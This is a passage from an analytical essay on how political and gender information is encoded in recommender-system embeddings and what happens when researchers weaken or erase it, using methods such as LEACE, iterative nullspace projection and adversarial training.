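They also attribute most of the difference between genres to sport, whose total was −521, compared with 91 for true crime. But a total depends on how many podcasts a genre contains, and the accuracy figures for their genre classifier imply about 3.4 sports podcasts for every true-crime one. The average cosines with the direction between the two genders' average positions were much closer in size, at −0.234 for sport and 0.138 for true crime.

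The choice of direction can reverse a conclusion. After the researchers removed gender from the input, true crime's association with women fell from 0.138 to 0.129 along the direction between the averages, but rose from 0.132 to 0.182 along the classifier's direction. Yet the two directions look similar in the model without gender, with a cosine of 0.89.

### What direct access settles

Spotify's researchers studied the company's own embedding, so they avoided the main doubt about the reconstruction of X's friend recommender, which is whether the reconstructed embedding resembles the real one. They also retrained the model without the gender input and found that this input had contributed some of the gender information in the embedding. Outsiders can't run that experiment on a private model. Community Notes gives them nearly direct access, because they can fit the published model to the ratings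 and check the results against X's decisions.

Access to a model doesn't provide good labels for its users. Only X can link Community Notes contributors to their accounts. X's researchers compared the factor with contributors' stated politics during the American pilot, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had to work from the accounts that wrote the criticised posts. Spotify had a gender label for each user in the test, but the label had only two categories.

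Age could also confound the test. Beattie and colleagues reduced differences in country and language by limiting it to American users and English podcasts, but they did not adjust for age. If the women in the sample were younger than the men, part of the "gender direction" would encode age, and retraining without the gender input wouldn't reveal this.

The two cases differ most in whether they show that the internal values affect what users see. In Community Notes, the published formula shows that the factor affects which notes appear, because the software estimates each note's intercept together with the factors. The Spotify study shows that gender is encoded in the positions of users and podcasts, but the researchers left analysis of the ranked lists for future work, so the study doesn't establish whether a woman and a man with the same listening history would receive different recommendations.

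## What happens when the labelled dimensions are weakened or removed

Spotify's researchers found gender in their embedding but did not test whether it changed anyone's recommendations. To test for such an effect, a researcher weakens or deletes the part of a trained embedding that encodes the attribute, leaves the rest unchanged, and recomputes the recommendations.

A correlation can't replace this step, because an embedding can encode an attribute that has no effect on the ranking.

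Researchers have weakened or removed labelled dimensions in two of the political embeddings, those of the model trained on shared links and of the copy of X's friend recommender. The political diversity of the recommendations fell in the first experiment and rose in the second.

### Weakening stored dimensions

Faverjon and colleagues used attenuation, which multiplies the chosen coordinates of every user and every item by (1 − α). At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the dimension is gone. Because the inner product multiplies a user's coordinate by an item's, the contribution of a weakened dimension j falls by the square:

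(1 − α)p_uj · (1 − α)q_ij = (1 − α)² · p_uj·q_ij

Suppose a left-wing site has a score of 5 for some user, 4 of which come from a political dimension, and a mainstream site has a score of 3, none of it political.

| α | Left-wing site | Mainstream site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 3.56 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 2.96 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The mainstream site overtakes at α = 0.29, when half of the political contribution has already gone.

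Attenuation works on the axes as the model stores them, so it makes sense only if those axes have a fixed meaning, as they may in a non-negative factorization. In an unconstrained factorization, the axes can be rotated without changing any recommendation, but the rotation would change what attenuating a given axis removes.

### Deleting a direction, and why one deletion may not be enough

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti deleted directions instead. If w is a direction of length 1, the projection

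p → p − (w · p)w

gives every account the same position, zero, along w and leaves its position along all perpendicular directions unchanged. For w they took the direction that correlates most strongly with Left-Right position.

Regression finds the best direction for predicting an attribute, but deleting that direction may leave some of the attribute behind. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, and that they and the attribute all have a variance of 1. The dimensions correlate at 0.5 with each other, and at 0.6 and 0.3 with the attribute. The best prediction of the attribute is 0.6 times the first dimension. Regression gives the second a weight of zero because its correlation with the attribute (0.3) is what we would expect from its correlation with the first (0.5 × 0.6). But if we delete the first dimension, the second still correlates with the attribute at 0.3.

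One remedy is to repeat the procedure. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a protected attribute, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated both steps with a new classifier on what was left, a method they called iterative nullspace projection. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did the same with CCA, stopping when the best remaining direction's correlation with Left-Right position fell below 0.194, the threshold for significance.

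Repetition can be wasteful. In the example, the second round deletes the second dimension and nothing remains of the embedding. A better choice is to delete the direction formed by the covariances themselves, c = (0.6, 0.3). The covariance between the attribute and positions along any direction v is

cov(v · p, a) = v · c

so every direction perpendicular to c has a covariance of zero with the attribute. Here the surviving direction is "twice the second coordinate minus the first", and 2 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. A single deletion removes all linear correlation, and one dimension survives.

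Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove the general result that a linear transformation of an embedding removes all linear information about an attribute if and only if it reduces the covariance direction to zero. For an attribute with categories, such as gender, this is equivalent to giving the users in every category the same average embedding.

Many transformations meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that moves the positions least, measured by the average squared change. With one attribute, and positions measured from their average, the formula comes down to

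p → p − c · (w · p) / (w · c)

where w holds the regression weights. In the example, w is (0.6, 0), so a user at (x, y) moves to (0, y − 0.5x). LEACE deletes the first coordinate and subtracts from the second the part that the first predicts. The average squared change is 1.25, compared with 1.4 for the perpendicular deletion of c.

Another advantage of LEACE for recommenders is that it makes the smallest change however we stretch the axes to measure distance. Some factorizations allow arbitrary rescaling of the axes, which alters how a perpendicular deletion affects the scores but not how LEACE does.

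Deleting the covariance direction once from the copy of X's embedding would have left 255 of the 256 dimensions, whereas the repeated procedure removes another dimension in every round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two approaches for removing gender from word embeddings. A single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages removed linear information about gender roughly as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and it changed fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. A friend recommender works by finding near neighbours, so unnecessary deletions could change its suggestions for reasons unrelated to politics.

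### Weakening the Left and Right dimensions of the link recommender

Faverjon and colleagues weakened L3 and L4, the dimensions they had matched to the Right and the Left, in 21 equal steps from α = 0 to α = 1. At each step they recommended ten web domains to every user and averaged the results within each of five groups, from far left to far right.

Accuracy fell in all five groups. The drop in Hits@10 ranged from 0.02 for the Right to 0.11 for the far left. The article calls these losses "marginal", which is fair for the Right but not for the far left. A loss of 0.02 is about 6 per cent of the model's overall score of 0.35, and a loss of 0.11 is about 31 per cent, although the far left's own starting score may have differed from the average. A far-left user loses about one correct site from a list of ten that typically had three or four.

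The far left lost most, which makes sense because L4 had the strongest relationship with Left-Right position and mainly identified committed left-wingers. If L4 had represented something unrelated to politics, we would have no particular reason to expect the damage to be concentrated there.

The recommendations also moved towards the political centre for every group. Each domain's position was the average Left-Right position of the users who shared it, weighted by how often they did so. A national broadcaster that users across the spectrum share therefore scores near the middle whatever its editorial line, so "centrist" here partly means "with a mixed audience". But the classification of French outlets by their hyperlinks, which doesn't use audience data, also showed partisan outlets losing ground to the "hyper-center", the category for the most cited, traditional media.

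Each list also became less politically diverse. For example, a left-wing user's ten recommendations might be five left-wing sites at 3 on the scale and five mainstream sites at 5, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If weakening L4 replaces four of the left-wing sites with mainstream ones, the list still has no right-wing sites, the average moves to 4.8, and the standard deviation drops to 0.6.

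The ten dimensions left after removing L3 and L4 probably still carry some political information, so the experiment does not show what happens when all of it is removed. In the earlier version of the model, a regression on all the dimensions predicted Left-Right position much better than a single dimension did. Deleting the covariance direction from users' positions would be more thorough, but it would introduce negative coordinates and lose the one-sided dimensions that made the model easy to label.

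In *How algorithms recommend political content on social networks*, a set of slides on the same experiment, Faverjon and Ramaciotti Morales ask whether the result would generalize, and suggest that it depends on recommending only the top items and on "filter bubbles". The first matters because the sites that enter the top ten when the political dimensions are weakened are the ones with the next-highest scores, which in this panel are the big national outlets. A list of 200 sites would have extended beyond those outlets and might have changed quite differently.

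### Removing Left-Right from the copy of X's embedding

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared recommendations from their reconstructed embedding before and after removing Left-Right information. For each of the 26,509 accounts, they scored every other account it didn't already follow and recommended the top 50.

| Measure | Result of the removal |
|---|---|
| Spread of recommended accounts on the Left-Right scale | up, d = 0.477 |
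| Similarity of the topics that old and new recommendations post about (1 = identical) | 0.948 |
| Gap in news interest between a user and the recommended accounts | unchanged, d = −0.009 |
| Information about which recommendations X really made | down 20.6% |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the spread were normally distributed before and after the removal, a d of 0.477 would mean that a random list from after it was more politically mixed than a random list from before it about 63 per cent of the time. That is a moderate change, and many lists would still be one-sided.

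The paper's conclusion that removal affects relevance only marginally rests mainly on the topic measures. These are poorly suited to detecting the loss that matters because the topics are broad, such as "News & Social Concern". If the recommender replaces a left-wing campaigner with a right-wing one, and both post constantly about the news, the topics stay the same and the measure shows no loss of relevance, even though the user may find the replacement less relevant.

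The 0.948 score also needs a baseline. It comes from comparing the combined topics of 50 accounts with those of another 50 from the same collection, where news is the most discussed topic. Two random lists might well score high too, because averaging over 50 accounts removes many of the differences between them. Unless random lists score much lower, 0.948 is weak evidence that the procedure preserved relevance.

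Only the last row of the table is based on what X actually recommended. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti held out a tenth of the real recommendations from training and used them to measure the mutual information between the scores and whether X had made a given recommendation. It fell by about a fifth after the removal. This is hard to translate into a number of wrong recommendations, because accuracy need not fall by the same proportion. But the drop does not look marginal, and it is better evidence than the topic measures that X's recommendations were related to the deleted directions.

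### Why diversity fell in one experiment and rose in the other

The kind of item partly explains this. A domain's position is an average over everyone who shares it, so popular domains cluster near the middle of the scale and a list of them has little spread. An account's position reflects the politics of one person or organisation, so a list of accounts chosen without regard to politics will contain accounts from both sides and have a large spread.

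The form of the models probably contributes as well. In the link recommender, dimensions can only add to a score, so deleting L3 changes nothing for a left-wing user who has a zero on it. Deleting L4 lowers the scores of left-wing sites, so mainstream sites move up the ranking. Right-wing sites gain much less because few of them had high scores to begin with.

X's embedding allows negative coordinates, so its Left-Right direction can raise the scores of accounts on the user's side and lower the scores of accounts on the other side. Deleting the direction removes both effects, so a right-wing account that shares a left-wing user's other interests can reach the top of that user's list.

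The experiments also differed in their candidates and measures. The friend recommender left out accounts the user already followed, while the link recommender was tested on how well it found domains the user had shared, including their regular newspapers. One experiment used lists of ten and the other used lists of 50. Only 31 per cent of the accounts in the X study have a measured political position, so if the researchers computed the spread from measured positions alone, they would have had about 16 positions for a typical list of 50.

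The two results therefore don't contradict each other, and neither supports a general rule about how removing political information affects diversity. An engineer who wants people to see more from the other political side would have to check the new recommendation lists, because removing the political dimensions may just lead the system to recommend more national press.

### Whether other deletions would have done the same

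Deleting almost any part of an embedding will change the recommendations and make them less accurate. The change is evidence about politics only if it differs from the changes that other deletions produce.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed controls for this problem in BERT, a language model that predicts words. They used iterative projection to remove the directions that encoded a grammatical property from the model's internal values, then measured how well it still predicted words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The model's accuracy before any removal was 94 per cent.

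| Property removed | Accuracy of reading it beforehand | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | After random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing grammatical relations did severe damage, but random deletions did nearly as much, because the procedure deleted 738 of the model's 768 dimensions. In a second experiment, in which the model had to predict hidden words, targeted and random deletions had exactly the same result. The evidence that the model uses part of speech is much clearer, because random deletions lowered performance by 4 points and targeted ones by 32.

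By contrast, deleting the information about where phrases start did no harm, even though a classifier could read it from the internal values with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. The model had encoded the property but wasn't using it at that point. Across the six properties they tested, Elazar and colleagues found no significant relationship between how easily a property could be read and how much removing it mattered.

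The link recommender would be easy to test in this way. It has 12 dimensions, so 45 pairs include neither L3 nor L4. Deleting each pair in turn would show whether a loss of 0.11 for the far left is unusual, and whether the shift towards the hyper-centre is specific to the political dimensions. Deleting a dimension for sport could also push people towards the big national outlets, because those outlets score well on several dimensions at once.

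Random directions would be too weak a comparison in the copy of X's embedding, because accounts vary much more along some directions than others, and the Left-Right direction may be one along which they vary a lot. The control directions should account for as much of the variation in scores as the political ones do.

In their supplement, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also applied the procedure to other attributes. Removing Left-Right position changed the set of recommended accounts the most, which shows that the effect depends on the attribute removed. However, the procedure continues until no significant correlation remains, so an attribute that the embedding encodes strongly, such as Left-Right position, may take more rounds than a weakly encoded one, such as gender. If the procedure deleted 20 directions for politics and three for gender, the number of deletions could explain the difference.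 Deleting the same number of directions for each attribute would show whether it does.

Another difficulty is that the labels and the embedding both depend on follow links. The deleted directions may therefore contain information about who follows whom that isn't strictly political, and losing it would change a list of suggested friends.

Elazar and colleagues used a second control to check whether a deletion had removed more than its target. They gave the deleted property back to the model as an extra input and retrained its final layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74 per cent for grammatical relations, so in that case the procedure must have destroyed other information as well. Researchers could run the same test on a recommender by deleting L3 and L4, adding each user's measured Left-Right position as a new coordinate, and refitting the items' coordinates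 to it. If accuracy for the far left recovered, politics would account for the loss. If it didn't, L4 must have held something else, such as a taste for environmental news that the Left-Right scale captures only in part.

### Political information that survives removal

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that their procedure removes only linearly encoded information. They argue that this is enough, because X's recommender scores accounts by inner products. It isn't enough in general. Suppose an embedding contains four equally large groups:

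| Group | Position |
|---|---|
| Left-wing trade unionists | (1, 0) |
| Left-wing environmentalists | (−1, 0) |
| Right-wing Catholics | (0, 1) |
| Right-wing business owners | (0, −1) |

Left-wing and right-wing users have the same average position, (0, 0), so no direction correlates with Left-Right position and Belrose and colleagues' condition is met. But the inner product is 1 for two trade unionists, 0 for a trade unionist and a member of either right-wing group, and −1 for a trade unionist and an environmentalist. The recommender will therefore offer trade unionists other trade unionists, all of whom are left-wing.

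The guarantee applies to one account's scores across all users. For an account at (1, 0), left-wing users have scores of 1 and −1, which average 0, and right-wing users have scores of 0. But a recommender compares accounts for one user and keeps the top few, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that two groups can have the same average score while one still tends to rank above the other. If three left-wing users score −1, −1 and 2 and three right-wing users all score 0, both averages are zero, but a random right-wing user outranks a random left-wing one two times out of three. The paper also distinguishes removal over a whole population from removal within each category of the task. If a score rose with right-wing views among sports fans and fell with them among music fans, the two trends could cancel out overall, but users' views could still be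 predicted from the score within each group.

Comparing the new lists with lists drawn at random can give some idea of how much political information survived in the X experiment. If political positions still varied less in the new lists than in the random ones, the recommender was still favouring accounts from the user's own side, whether through nonlinear traces of political position or through interests that correlate with it. Training a neural network to predict Left-Right position from the altered embedding would test for nonlinear traces more directly.

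Some methods are designed to remove these traces. The one in *Shielded Representations* (2023) trains a neural network to predict the attribute from the embedding, then moves each embedding towards the network's decision boundary, where it favours no category. The method is also meant to avoid repeated linear projections, which shrink the embedding and would eventually reduce it to zero. Distributional methods, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, go further and try to make the embedding completely independent of the attribute. Another method covered there, SPLINCE, removes only linear information but preserves the embedding's covariance with the task the system has to perform. For a recommender, that would mean preserving whatever predicts people's choices. When politics itself predicts those choices, there is a limit to how far a method can remove politics and still preserve what predicts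 them.

Research on recommenders has mostly taken a different route, adversarial training. Two networks train against each other. One produces the users' embeddings and recommends items from them, and the other, the adversary, tries to infer a protected attribute from the embeddings. The first network's objective is roughly

recommendation error − λ × adversary's error

so it gains by recommending well and by making the adversary fail, with λ setting the balance. Ganhör and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, used this method to remove gender from a recommender that compresses each user's history into an embedding. Earlier work had put filters on top of finished embeddings. Their model learns from the start to leave the attribute out. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder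 Recommenders* (2024) extended the approach from one attribute at a time to several at once.

An adversary can detect nonlinear traces of an attribute, but even when it finds none, a new classifier trained on the final embeddings may still find some. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training did not remove all of the information.

Adversarial training is also less suitable for finding out what an existing recommender uses, because it produces a new recommender. If the new one is just as accurate, then good recommendations are possible without the attribute, but the original may still have relied on it.

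### What a changed list shows about use

In both experiments, deleting coordinates changed the recommendations, so those coordinates must have affected the ranking in each model. In the link recommender, the changes also went in the direction expected from the labels, towards the centre from both sides, and hurt the far left most. The model was therefore probably using information closely tied to politics.

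Deleting L4 doesn't establish that political opinion itself produced the original recommendations, because L4 may partly reflect concern for the environment, and deleting a coordinate removes everything it stands for. Someone who shares Reporterre because they care about rivers may lose it from their recommendations whatever their politics.

An unchanged recommendation list is also ambiguous. If two dimensions carry the same political information, deleting one may change the list very little because the other is still there. So it helps to check, after any deletion, how well the remaining dimensions predict the attribute.

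Applying either result to X requires further assumptions. X's real system chooses from hundreds of millions of accounts, far more than the copy ranks. That larger pool may contain plenty of accounts that share both a user's interests and their politics, so removing a Left-Right direction could affect diversity less than in the copy. Other parts of X's system might also have restored the political pattern from other data, such as which accounts a user's friends follow. The link recommender suggests whole websites rather than individual posts.

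A deletion would not be permanent either. The follow links would still contain political information, and the model would learn it again in the next round of training, just as Spotify's model recovered gender from listening histories. The platform would therefore have to repeat the deletion for each new version of the model. It would also need political labels for some of its users to find the direction, and creating those labels means processing political opinions, which European law restricts.

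No users saw the altered recommendations in either experiment. The accuracy figures measure how well a model reproduces past behaviour, which X's algorithms had partly shaped. People might ignore the more diverse suggestions, or like them better than the test implies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that research on the effects of more diverse recommendations is mixed, and that some evidence suggests exposure to opposing views can increase hostility between political camps. X could test the effects by removing the direction from its embedding for a random sample of consenting users, then comparing what they were shown and whom they followed with the same data for everyone else.
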